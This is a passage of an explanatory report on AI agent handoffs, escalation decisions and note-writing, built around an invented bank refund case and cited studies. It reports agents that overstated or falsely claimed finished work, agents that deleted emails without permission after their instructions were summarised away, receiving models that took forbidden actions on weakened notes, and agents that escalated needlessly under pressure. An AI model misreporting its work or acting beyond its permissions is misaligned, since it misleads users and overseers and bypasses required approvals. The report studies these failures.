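Agents that overstated their success had often done real work. In 110 of the claims, part of the required work was missing. In 71, the result failed under a condition the agent had promised to handle. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. In one such case, an agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it in the real program. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the test, named the stand-in, and said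 that nobody had yet checked the plugin in the real program.

The bank's agent had also done real work. A receiver who verifies each step may trust the whole note, even though none of the steps shows that the hotel charged the customer twice.

After a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were 3 messages and 5.57 minutes. These times exclude the time users spent reading, thinking and typing. The figures also apply only when the agent is still available to answer, which may not be the case after an escalation.

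### Why an admission deserves more trust than a claim of success

A receiver who can't check everything needs to know which statements to check first. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) offer some guidance in *AgentSWE*. They asked coding agents to build or improve other agents to a customer's written requirements, then compared 61 of the final reports with the record of what the coding agents had done.

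The record contradicted nine of the 40 reports in which the agent said it had completed the work, and none of the other 21, in which it admitted that it had finished only part of the work or had failed. The researchers counted a report as contradicted only if it conflicted with the agent's own files, actions or feedback. They did not fault an agent that described its tests honestly if its product later failed on new cases.

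One agent reported that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases, but it had never run that version. Another described improvements it had made to a file, but it had discarded the later version containing them and delivered a file identical to the one it started with.

Twenty-one reports are too few to show that admissions are always true. If one in ten admissions were false, a sample of that size would still contain no false ones about 11% of the time. But the pattern is useful to a receiver who has only two minutes. The receiver can probably believe the bank's agent when it writes that it has not contacted the merchant, but should look for the evidence when it writes that it has confirmed the duplicate.

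An agent may truthfully admit to one gap in its work without mentioning others. In OverclaimBench, the agents that admitted to leaving files unread also missed the largest share of the planted defects.

### Requirements that turn into remarks

A note can mention a missing approval and still lead the receiver to act without it. The experiments in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* examine how this happens. The researchers describe a blocker by four fields, shown here with the values they would have at the bank:

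- *stop status*: the action is forbidden for now (do not refund the £640)
- *prerequisite*: what has to happen first (approval of this refund)
- *owner*: who can resolve the blocker (the fraud team)
- *fallback*: what the receiver may do in the meantime (request the approval)

Each trial has three stages, all carried out by language models. A reviewer with access to the full policy identifies the blocker, a writer produces the handoff note, and a receiver reads the note and chooses from a list of actions, some of which the policy forbids. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in all 1,296 trials of the main experiment, so the system had the information before the handoff.

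In one task, the company wants to send a vendor a summary before a deadline, but the security team has not approved it. The reviewer flags the missing approval, but the handoff note describes it as a formality that someone will complete later and that should not hold up the deadline. The receiving model acknowledges that the approval is missing but does not treat this as a reason to wait, and asks to send the summary anyway.

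The researchers varied how the writer produced the note and measured how often the note weakened a blocker and how often the receiving model chose a forbidden action. They counted a blocker as weakened if the note turned it into a caveat, postponed it, dropped it or lost details needed to act on it. The table gives results for six of the conditions.

| How the writer treated the blocker | Blocker weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
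|---|---|---|
| Passed it on unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened the note but kept its structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted the blocker into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for someone later to settle (*ownership deferral*) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised over several simulated steps (*multi-hop compression*) | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Multi-hop compression damaged the most notes, but ownership deferral led to about twice as many forbidden actions. This may be because a note that leaves the approval for later suggests that the receiver can go ahead now, whereas a compressed note may only lack information. Shortened notes that kept their structure led to no forbidden actions, so brevity alone does not explain the harm.

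### Repairing the note

The researchers then took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each one to the receiving model in two set-ups. The model recognised the blocker in 6.2% of these 128 runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. After the researchers inserted all four fields into the same notes, the model recognised the blocker in 99.2% of runs and never chose a forbidden action.

The stop status mattered most. When the researchers inserted every field except the stop status, recognition fell to 40.6% and forbidden actions rose to 7.0%. Leaving out any one of the other fields produced no forbidden actions. In a related experiment with newly written notes, adding the stop status alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding the prerequisite alone cut them only to 73.4%. For the bank, this suggests that "The fraud team has not approved the refund" is weaker than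 "Do not refund until the fraud team approves."

The repair added four facts, but when the researchers inserted the fallback, they also replaced the note's recommended action with it, so the fully repaired note gave the model an alternative action. The experiment therefore shows that the whole package works, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the wording.

The researchers also reduced forbidden actions without repairing the notes. When they told the receiving model to check for visible authorisation, it chose a forbidden action in only 1.6% of runs. A bank could likewise train its staff to look up the approval before every large refund. That would protect the refunds, but if an employee forwarded the note to a colleague in another department, the colleague would still receive the damaged version.

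### What the blocker study means for human receivers

The rates of forbidden action do not predict how often a bank employee would pay out without approval. In the basic set-up, the researchers told the receiving model to treat the note as authoritative, take the fallback if the note contained an explicit blocker, and proceed despite caveats. These instructions nearly guarantee that a model following them will act on a weakened note and stop at a repaired one. An employee who knows the £500 rule may stop at the mere mention of a missing approval, or phone the fraud team.

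In some conditions, the researchers also added deadlines, apparent agreement among colleagues, or a similar past case, all of which give a writer reasons to play down a blocker. Real cases contain such pressures too. The bank's customer, for example, wants the money before leaving tomorrow. But the researchers added these pressures on purpose, so the experiment cannot show how often they would distort a note in ordinary use.

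Summaries sometimes weakened blockers even without heavy pressure. In a separate comparison with 48 trials per condition, a light summary weakened 25% of the blockers and led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff, which simulated two rounds of summary, weakened all of them, and the receiving model chose a forbidden action in 54.2% of trials. The notes also differed in format, so the extra round may not be the only cause.

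The share of weakened blockers also varied widely by model, from 16.2% to 70.4% across the six configurations in the main experiment. A bank would have to measure this share for its own agent.

The findings about the notes apply to handoffs to people better than the findings about the receiver do, because the notes are already flawed before anyone reads them. The study had no human participants, so how people respond to such notes remains untested. Bishop and colleagues, who scored handover reports by their estimated usefulness, also say the next step is a test with people who resume the task.

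An experienced employee who reads "fraud team approval still outstanding" knows the refund has to wait, but a new employee whose customer wants the money before a flight could take it as a reminder to finish the paperwork after paying the refund.

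## Deciding when to hand a case over

A handoff can begin when the agent calls an escalation tool, a monitoring program flags the conversation, or an employee who is watching steps in. A large experiment at Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba, allows a comparison of these triggers in real customer service.

### The Taobao experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 chats handled by 647 customer service workers in August 2024. For the second half of the month, Alibaba gave 302 randomly chosen workers an AI agent to supervise, while the other 345 worked without one. The agent took only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats. Its supervisors handled their remaining chats themselves.

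Two programs monitored the agent's chats, one for frustration in the customer's messages and the other for requests the agent couldn't handle. When either found a problem, the supervisor took over and finished the chat. Supervisors could also take over on their own initiative. Each chat had a supervisor who could watch it from the start, which gave supervisors an advantage over the receiver at the bank.

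In the standard chats, customers gave ratings 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale when the worker had an agent. These chats were also about 15% shorter. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days did not change significantly. In the chats that supervisors handled themselves, ratings rose by 0.09 points, perhaps because supervisors switched away from these chats less often.

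The researchers compared the kinds of escalation by matching 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that a worker without an agent had handled from start to finish. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their matches.

| How the agent's chat continued | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program flagged a request beyond the agent's ability (*technical escalation*) | 4,879 | +21% | no significant change | no significant change |
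| Program flagged frustration (*emotional escalation*) | 954 | +50% | +6.0 percentage points | −0.928 |
| Supervisor stepped in | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| Agent finished alone | 3,874 | −48% | no significant change | −0.858 |

The paper gives the increases as 19.1% for technical escalations and 40.8% for emotional ones, but these figures are differences in logarithms. The table converts them to ordinary percentages.

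Workers who took over technical escalations needed more time but matched the quality of chats without an AI agent. Emotional escalations took even longer, and customers were less satisfied and more likely to come back. When supervisors stepped in on their own initiative, the chats took the least extra time, and ratings dropped more than in technical escalations but less than in emotional ones.

In the last row, customers rated the chats that the agent finished alone almost as poorly as the emotional escalations, though their problems returned no more often than usual. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the agent's style of communication. Some of the dissatisfaction after an emotional escalation may therefore come from talking to the agent at length rather than from the handoff.

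### Late transfers and reduced effort

Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor results of emotional escalations to late transfers, after which workers made less effort. The program usually flagged frustration towards the end of a chat, whereas technical escalations and supervisors' own interventions came much earlier. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. A language model that assessed the transcripts classed 44% of the workers as proactive after emotional escalations and 58% after technical ones, but rated their empathy about the same. The researchers suggest that workers make less effort when a chat looks beyond saving.

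The evidence that workers reduced their effort is modest. One message in ten is a small difference, and an upset customer may give the worker less to reply to. Workers also contributed a smaller share of the conversation after emotional escalations (43% compared with 65%), but anyone who joins a chat late will have a smaller share of it, regardless of effort.

More seriously, the matching may miss frustration that develops after the customer's first message. The researchers matched chats on twelve variables, including the type of problem, the tone of that first message and the worker's past performance. Suppose nine in every hundred customers with a payment problem become angry no matter who serves them. The emotional escalations would consist of such customers, while their matches would come from all hundred and mostly stay calm. The emotional escalations would then get lower ratings even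 if the agent and the late transfer had done no harm.

Supervisors also chose which chats to take over, and may have picked those they thought they could save. Alibaba randomly assigned the agent to workers but did not randomise the moment of transfer, so the experiment doesn't prove that earlier transfers would have produced better ratings. The experiment also did not vary the content of a handoff note, and the paper describes no such note, so the results don't show whether a better note would have helped the workers who took over late.

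A company can still choose triggers that don't depend on the customer getting angry first. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. A second language model checks the chat for reasons to end it, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop, and then directs the customer to a more suitable route, such as a specialist team's phone line. In the bank's own tests, more than 90% of the handoffs this model triggered were appropriate, and it caught more than 90% of those that were needed. But the tests used set trigger phrases, and real customers may describe their distress in ways that are harder to recognise.

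### A rule for weighing the costs

When no such trigger applies, the decision depends on how likely the agent is to be right and what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's intended action is right, *W* the cost of a wrong action, and *L* the cost of the labour when a person takes over. If the agent acts, errors cost an average of (1 − *p*)*W*. If it escalates, the company pays *L*. The agent should therefore escalate when

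(1 − *p*)*W* > *L*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *L*/*W*.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent minimises expected cost by handing a case over when its errors would cost more on average than an employee's time, provided that it accurately estimates its probability of being right. If a wrong action costs £200 and an employee's time costs £8, the threshold for acting is a 96% chance of being right. At 95%, the agent's errors would cost £10 on average, so paying £8 for an employee is worthwhile. At 97%, the average falls to £6 and the agent should act.

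In the invented bank case, the agent is 60% likely to be right about a £640 refund. Paying it would lose the bank an average of £256, so the rule clearly favours escalation. But the rule applies only to decisions that the agent is allowed to make, and refunds above £500 need the fraud team's approval. The agent would therefore have to escalate even if it were 99% likely to be right, when the average loss would be only £6.40, less than the cost of the employee.

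It also treats escalation as a single choice, whereas an agent in a chat can escalate after any message. If customers become more frustrated as the chat goes on, a late escalation may take more of the employee's time, so an agent that will probably have to escalate should do it early. The bank's agent could have looked up the refund limit as soon as it saw the amount.

### When the receiver can also be wrong

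In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model, the person's preference defines the right answer, so escalation never leads to an error. The following extension is not in their paper. Suppose that the receiver makes a mistake with probability *e*, and that it costs as much as the agent's mistake would. Escalation then costs *L* + *eW* on average, and the agent should escalate when

(1 − *p*)*W* > *L* + *eW*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *e* − *L*/*W*.

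With the same costs of £200 and £8, the threshold is 91% if receivers are wrong 5% of the time. If poor notes raise that figure to 15%, the threshold falls to 81%. Take a case in which the agent is 85% likely to be right:

| Choice | Average cost of errors | Labour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | £30 | £0 | £30 |
| The agent escalates with a good note (*e* = 5%) | £10 | £8 | £18 |
| The agent escalates with a poor note (*e* = 15%) | £30 | £8 | £38 |

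A good note makes the escalation worth £12, but with a poor note the bank pays £8 for an employee who makes as many mistakes as the agent would have. The bank could respond by escalating less, but its rules require it to escalate some cases, and better notes would reduce errors in those too.

The probabilities and costs here are invented, and a real *e* would vary from case to case and may depend on *p*. If receivers simply accept the agent's conclusion, they are wrong exactly when the agent is, so *e* equals 1 − *p*. Escalation then costs £8 more than letting the agent act, no matter how doubtful the case.

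### What a handoff costs the customer

*L* should include the customer's time as well as the employee's, since the customer may have to wait and then explain the problem again. Wang, Zhu and colleagues reproduce an example chat in which a Taobao customer writes that they paid 653 but got only 598 back. The agent replies that the refund has gone through and there is no issue. When a worker takes over and asks about the order, the customer repeats that they paid 653. The worker then finds a service fee that was missing from the refund request, and the customer gets the rest of the money.

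Surveys confirm that people dislike repeating themselves. In Execs In The Know's *CX Leaders Trends & Insights* (2025), American adults in an online panel rated their frustration at having to repeat information at an average of about 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, in both 2024 and 2025. Between 265 and 290 people answered each question in the 2025 survey. Customer Experience Dive reports a survey of 1,001 American consumers by Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service. Sixty percent said they would repeat themselves only once before giving up on an automated service, and another 11% said they would leave the first time they had to.

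These figures describe annoyance and stated intentions, not how often customers have to repeat themselves after an AI agent hands them to a person, or how many then leave. A bank could measure repetition by counting how often customers in its own transcripts restate, after the handoff, something they had already told the agent.

### Where language models set the threshold

An agent may not follow the cost rule unless someone trains or instructs it to. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on four kinds of prediction: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer. Each model received a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. It then made a prediction and chose whether to act on it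 or escalate.

The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, so it usually acted even when its prediction was little better than a coin toss. For the smaller GPT-5-nano, it was 91%. Two other models had estimated thresholds above 100%, so they would escalate most cases even if the hint were always right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

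The models did not know what errors or escalations would cost, so no threshold is wrong in itself. The researchers therefore told two of the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the best threshold. They also let the models reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice.

| Instructions and reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
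|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Further training worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint and calculate the expected cost. It then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film task, which it had not been trained on. But without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, it scored only 48% to 68%.

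The training taught the model to use a probability, *p*, that it was given, but not to estimate one. When the bank's agent sees two matching hotel charges, nobody gives it a reliable probability, so it needs its own well-calibrated estimate, one that matches how often the agent is right.

### Missed and needless escalations

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether five small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, escalate when a case changes. The researchers wrote 40 healthcare scenarios and turned them into 400 short episodes, some with missing, outdated or conflicting information or a warning sign that arrives late. In each episode, the model had to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate.

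The models did best when the information was complete and consistent, choosing correctly up to 97% of the time. But even with instructions to check for uncertainty and risk, they missed between 32% and 97% of the necessary escalations. They often identified the danger without acting on it. In one episode, a patient wanted more thyroid medication and then reported palpitations, tremor and weight loss. Gemma-3-4B identified these as signs of too much thyroid hormone but asked for clarification instead of escalating.

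With the instructions about uncertainty, Qwen3.5-9B made 68% of the necessary escalations, up from 52%, but Gemma's share fell from 64% to 52%. Gemma had become more cautious, but it asked questions in cases that needed a clinician at once. A bank that adds "check for uncertainty" to its agent's instructions should therefore test whether the agent then escalates more of the right cases.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a separate program that looked for phrases signalling risk, conflict or missing information and could overrule the model. It reduced missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but wrongly escalated 7% to 17% of the episodes that didn't need escalation. When the researchers reworded 30 test phrases, for example replacing "shortness of breath" with "dyspnea", the program recognised none of them. One of the researchers, who was not a clinician, decided which episodes needed escalation,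 and larger models might do better. The benchmark is therefore more useful for showing how escalation fails than for predicting how often it would fail in a hospital.

Agents also escalate cases they should finish. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests chat assistants with simulated customers of different temperaments. In tasks where the assistant could hand off to a person, 3.8% of conversations with a neutral customer ended in a handoff, compared with 31.2% when the customer kept pressing after the assistant's decision. The graders judged 152 of those 179 handoffs to be wrong. In one task, 17 of 20 models passed the customer to a manager, although they had the answer and the policy required them to give it and close the case. At the bank, such an agent would spend an employee's time on the most persistent customers rather than the most doubtful cases.

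The overall escalation rate can't reveal either kind of mistake. On Taobao, workers took over 65% of the agent's matched chats. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) cites usage data from Baumann and colleagues in which software agents escalated 1% to 3% of the time. Either rate could be right for its setting, or the agents could have missed many necessary escalations or made many needless ones.

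### Asking a question instead of handing over

Sometimes an agent needs only one fact from a person to continue. The bank's agent might ask a colleague for the merchant's reference numbers and keep the case until the answer arrives. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested agents' ability to ask for missing information in 300 programming and database tasks. They removed several pieces of information from each task, obscured them or made them contradictory, and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated person. The tool supplied the missing information only if the question was specific enough.

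In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the four models tested solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved between 1% and 39%. Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, the highest score on the benchmark's leaderboard was 79.67, compared with 38.33 for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the original paper.

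A separate score penalises agents that ask too much. It combines the share of gaps that the agent asks about with the share of its questions that concern a real gap. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps scores only 14.5%, because 46 of its questions were unnecessary. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with rewards based on this score, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in a domain it had not trained on.

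Agents usually discover what they need to ask only once they are working on a task. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had the task description alone. So a bank can't rely on a single check at the start of a chat to identify the cases that need a person. The request for a hotel refund, for example, looks routine until the agent finds that the statement has no reference numbers.

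## Building the case record before the note is written

When the bank's agent decides to escalate, the facts the receiver needs are spread across the bank's systems, the chat, and the agent's own inferences. Software can gather them by summarising the whole record at the end, taking notes as the case proceeds, or comparing the agent's account with the bank's system logs and merging the two (*reconciliation*).

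### Summarising at the end

An end summary is the easiest method to build because it takes only one request to a language model. Agents that run for hours already depend on such summaries because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's record approaches that limit, the software replaces it with a summary, a step developers call *compaction*. The agent then works from the summary much as a receiver works from a note.

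Compaction tends to lose prohibitions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules, one of which banned internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, although the software had instructed the model to keep constraints. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without knowing what is forbidden. "Do not refund until the fraud team approves" is the kind of instruction that tends to be lost.

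An agent that reads such a summary may do what the user ruled out. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. In one set of tests, summaries kept up to about 90% of such instructions when the record was 10,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and fewer as it grew to 100,000. A summary should therefore preserve a brief chat about a hotel bill better than a day of programming. But whatever the length, nobody can detect the errors in a summary from the summary alone, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out.

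### What hospitals have learned from end summaries

Hospitals have had doctors judge notes that language models drafted from patient records. In an early study, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 1,600 records of emergency patients admitted to a New York hospital and used 1,500 of them to train a small model, Llama-2 7B, to write handoff notes for the ward. Fixed rules filled in test results and medications, while the model wrote the history, possible diagnoses and plan.

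Three emergency physicians then rated the notes for 50 patients on five-point scales. The model's notes averaged 4.04 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, while physicians' notes averaged 4.36 and 4.50. Invented facts were rare and posed little risk. Gaps and faulty logic were more serious, and received the second-worst safety score in 8.7% and 7.3% of ratings. No physician's note received that score for either problem. Automatic measures that compare wording still ranked the model's notes above the physicians', so a hospital that relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the model's notes were better.

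In a later study, *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote one-sentence summaries for 99 emergency visits, using notes from each patient's last hospital stay. Emergency physicians compared each summary with the treating physician's sentence, without knowing which was which. The model's summaries scored higher than the physicians' for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and clinical usefulness (3.88 against 3.21). Overall, the reviewers preferred the model's sentence 50 times and the physician's 38 times, with 11 ties, a margin that chance could explain.

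The comparison also favored the model, because reviewers checked both sentences against the old notes, which were the model's only source. The treating physician had also met the patient, so anything the physician learned at the bedside looked unsupported. The researchers therefore treat the differences as upper limits. Similarly, someone who checked the bank agent's note against only the bank's logs would find no support for the customer's trip.

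Errors about timing were a particular problem. In early attempts, GPT-4o presented chronic conditions as new complaints and old test results as current ones. Adding three examples of similar cases to the instructions made these errors much less common but did not eliminate them.

Evidence from daily use comes mainly from AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at 50,123 consultations, of which only 467 had a written comment from the doctor. After the researchers removed 77 comments unrelated to safety, 18.5% of the rest concerned medication, such as a wrong name or dose. The comments show what kinds of error occur but not how often, because many doctors correct a draft without reporting the error. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, and one wrote 151 of the comments.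 *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a separate trial in which 47% of the staff surveyed said they had seen invented content.

Summaries seem to omit facts more often than they invent them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites Asgari and colleagues' evaluation of 12,999 sentences, which found a 1.47% rate of invention and a 3.45% rate of omission. According to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, doctors who used a summary tool inside their record system also reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information.

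A summary can also report a person's guess as fact. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* gives the example of a patient who says "I think this is anxiety" and a summary that attributes the symptoms to anxiety. The bank agent made the same mistake with the duplicate charge.

### Taking notes as the case proceeds

*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Airbnb built to take notes during a case. It serves human support staff, who often pass cases to one another. After every new message or call, a language model reads the conversation and the existing notes, then writes only what is new. For example, it adds a line if a guest wants a refund because they can't find the host, but adds nothing if the guest then writes "thank you". A smaller model removes lines that fall outside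 five categories, which include the customer's problem and solutions an employee offered.

Staff can correct each line as it appears. The model reads the corrected line the next time it runs, so the correction lasts. A fresh summary of the whole conversation would discard it. Airbnb also trains the model on these corrections, but only when they clearly improve a line, since some reflect an employee's personal taste.

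Airbnb uses GPT-4o to evaluate the notes. To test its judgments, the company had an expert audit 522 cases. GPT-4o caught 73% of the inaccurate notes the expert found, while ordinary human reviewers caught 46%. Both also raised many false alarms, and only 41% of GPT-4o's warnings were correct.

By this judge's scores, running notes were slightly more complete than an end summary. On 1,200 past cases, the notes scored 0.868 out of 1 for completeness, compared with 0.842 when the same model summarised the finished conversation. Both scored 0.996 for truthfulness. The filter shortened the notes by about a quarter but lowered their completeness score from 0.901 to 0.868.

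Time spent on cases fell by 3% at the sites that adopted running notes, relative to sites that kept the end summary. The reduction was 9% in the most complex cases, which involved three or more employees and therefore several handoffs. Airbnb did not choose the sites at random, so other differences between them may account for some of the reduction. The main drawback is the extra computing, because the model runs after every message instead of once.

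Running notes are updated when something happens, so they can miss what hasn't happened, such as a call to the hotel that nobody has made. None of Airbnb's five categories covers a missing approval either. A separate list can keep such items from being lost. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model copy every lasting instruction from the user into a register, which the software attached to the end summary. The summaries alone kept between 1% and 12% of the instructions, depending on the type of conversation, while the register kept 90% to 95%. But the small model read only the user's messages, so it would miss the bank's £500 limit, which comes from a rulebook. The bank's agent would have to add the limit to the register when it looked up the refund rules.

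The agent is also the best source for the reasons behind its inferences, if it records them at once. *Beyond Compaction* argues that an agent knows, while it works, which earlier findings each step depends on. If the bank's agent writes "probably a duplicate, 60%, reference numbers not seen" when it draws the inference, the doubt does not have to be reconstructed for a later summary.

Early notes can go out of date. If the customer postpones the trip, the note that they leave tomorrow becomes false, and so does any deadline based on it. AI agents handle such changes poorly. *STALE* (2026), a test with 400 conflicts between old and new information, shows that a model can recognise a stored fact as outdated and still act on it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents had the correct, latest value available in 55 difficult episodes but used it in only 30. *PACMI* (2026) proposes software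 that records which facts depend on others. When a fact changes, the software marks its dependent facts as invalid and keeps the old versions as history.

### Reconciling the account with the logs

Bishop and colleagues tested reconciliation with a computer game set on a hospital-like map. Thirteen students each had ten minutes to bring medication and messages to five patients, then five minutes to write a report for a successor. The game logged the rooms they entered and the items they delivered, but not what the characters told them, so the log and the report could each fill gaps in the other.

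Their software merges the two sources in six steps. At the bank, the system logs would replace the game's log, and the agent's account and the conversation would replace the player's report.

1. *Extract the facts.* A program turns each log entry into a fact. A language model rewrites the report in standard sentences, such as "Oliver is in room 2", and a program turns these into facts too. The bank's logs yield two charges and a frozen card. The conversation yields tomorrow's trip and the lack of another card, and the agent's account yields the supposed duplicate.
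2. *Align them.* The software works out which statements concern the same person or thing. At the bank, it would have to match "the extra hotel payment" in the chat to one of the two transactions.
3. *Detect conflicts.* The software compares matching facts and, if they disagree, keeps both versions and flags the conflict. If the agent wrote that the card still worked, the log would contradict it. If the agent forgot to mention the freeze, the log would reveal it.
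4. *Drop stale facts.* Later events replace earlier states. In the game, "Lily needs medication" disappears once Lily has received it. At the bank, "card active" gives way to "card frozen".
5. *Keep the provenance.* Each fact carries a label for the log, the report or both. Tomorrow's trip exists only in the conversation, so its label would name the customer as the source.
6. *Write the note.* A language model turns the merged facts into a report. Bishop and colleagues tried one version that included everything and another that concentrated on unfinished tasks.

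The fourth step can also record what has not happened, because a need stays in the record until an event meets it. If the software adds "this refund needs approval" when the agent looks up the rules, the entry stays open until the fraud team approves the refund. "The duplicate needs the merchant's reference numbers" could work the same way. The bank would have to write such rules for every type of case, which makes reconciliation the method that takes the most work to set up.

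### How well reconciliation worked

Bishop and colleagues estimated how much work each report would save a successor, who has to know where each patient is, what the patient needs and where to get it. They assigned each of these facts a fixed value for the effort of finding it without a report. A correct statement saves all of that effort, and a vague one saves part of it. For example, if a patient could be in any of five rooms and the report narrows this to two, it saves 1 − 2/5, or 60%, of the effort. The total is the *search effort saved*.

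The *misinformation cost* is a penalty for false statements, each of which counts as much as a search for that kind of fact. The researchers then combined the two measures:

combined cost = search effort left + 3 × misinformation cost

They chose the weight of 3 because a misled successor goes to the wrong place and still has to search afterwards. Suppose a full search takes 600 units, a report saves 450, and its false statements waste 40. The weighted total is then (600 − 450) + (3 × 40) = 270.

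The table gives the medians for four kinds of report. The merged report shown here is the version that focuses on unfinished tasks. GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, wrote all the reports except those written by the players.

| Report | Misinformation cost | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own report | 136 | 1,151 |
| Log and player's report, given directly to the model | 180 | 773 |
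| Log and player's report, merged in six steps | 46 | 370 |
| Log alone, processed in the same way | 0 | 275 |

The researchers compared the reports game by game, using Wilcoxon signed-rank tests corrected for multiple comparisons. Merged reports saved a median of 549 units of search effort, compared with 159 for the players' own reports (p < 0.001), and contained less misinformation (p < 0.001). When the model received both sources directly, its reports saved about as much effort as those from the six steps (p = 0.33) but contained four times as much misinformation (p = 0.004). It repeated the players' mistakes and added new ones. Leaving out finished tasks did not significantly reduce the effort saved (p = 0.96), and the shorter reports saved more per token.

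The log alone had the lowest median combined cost. Merged reports saved more effort than log-only reports (p = 0.01), but they also contained more misinformation (p = 0.039), because players misremembered names and places, and these errors could not always be corrected from the log. The errors add heavily to the combined cost because they have a weight of 3. The researchers picked that weight by hand and ran no significance tests on the combined cost, and a lower weight would make the merged reports look better. At the bank, a log-only note would omit the agent's guess about the duplicate, but it would also omit the trip that makes the case urgent.

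A stronger model removed most of the benefit of the six steps. When GPT-5.6-terra received both sources directly, its reports had a median combined cost of 203, compared with 233 when it wrote from the merged facts. Either way, more than half of its reports contained no misinformation. A bank with a current model may therefore get an equally accurate note without building the pipeline. However, the bank would not have the list of conflicts and sources that lets someone check the note. Bishop and colleagues consider that list valuable however good the model is.

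These results come from 13 games, and nobody resumed a game from any of the reports, so the scores only estimate how useful the reports would be. The game's log was always correct, while real logs can be late or wrong. The researchers deliberately kept dialogue out of the log, which made the players' reports more valuable. But a bank usually stores its chats, so it can check the agent's account of what the customer said, though not whether the customer was right.

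### Keeping the source with each fact

The pipeline stored the provenance of every fact, but the finished reports did not display it, so readers could not tell what the game had logged from what a player had remembered. One label for a whole note would not help much. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence, notes that a single answer can contain one claim with good support, another that goes beyond its source and a third that contradicts the evidence. Each fact therefore needs its own source label, as in this version of the bank's record.

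| Fact | Source | How the receiver can check it |
|---|---|---|
| There are two charges of £640 | Card statement | Open the statement |
| The card is frozen | Card system | Look up the card's status |
| One charge is a duplicate (60% likely) | Agent's inference | Get the merchant's reference numbers |
| The refund lacks approval | No approval in the fraud team's records | Look again before paying |
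| The customer travels tomorrow and has no other card | Customer's messages | Ask the customer |
| Nobody has contacted the merchant | No call or message in the bank's records | Ask the hotel |

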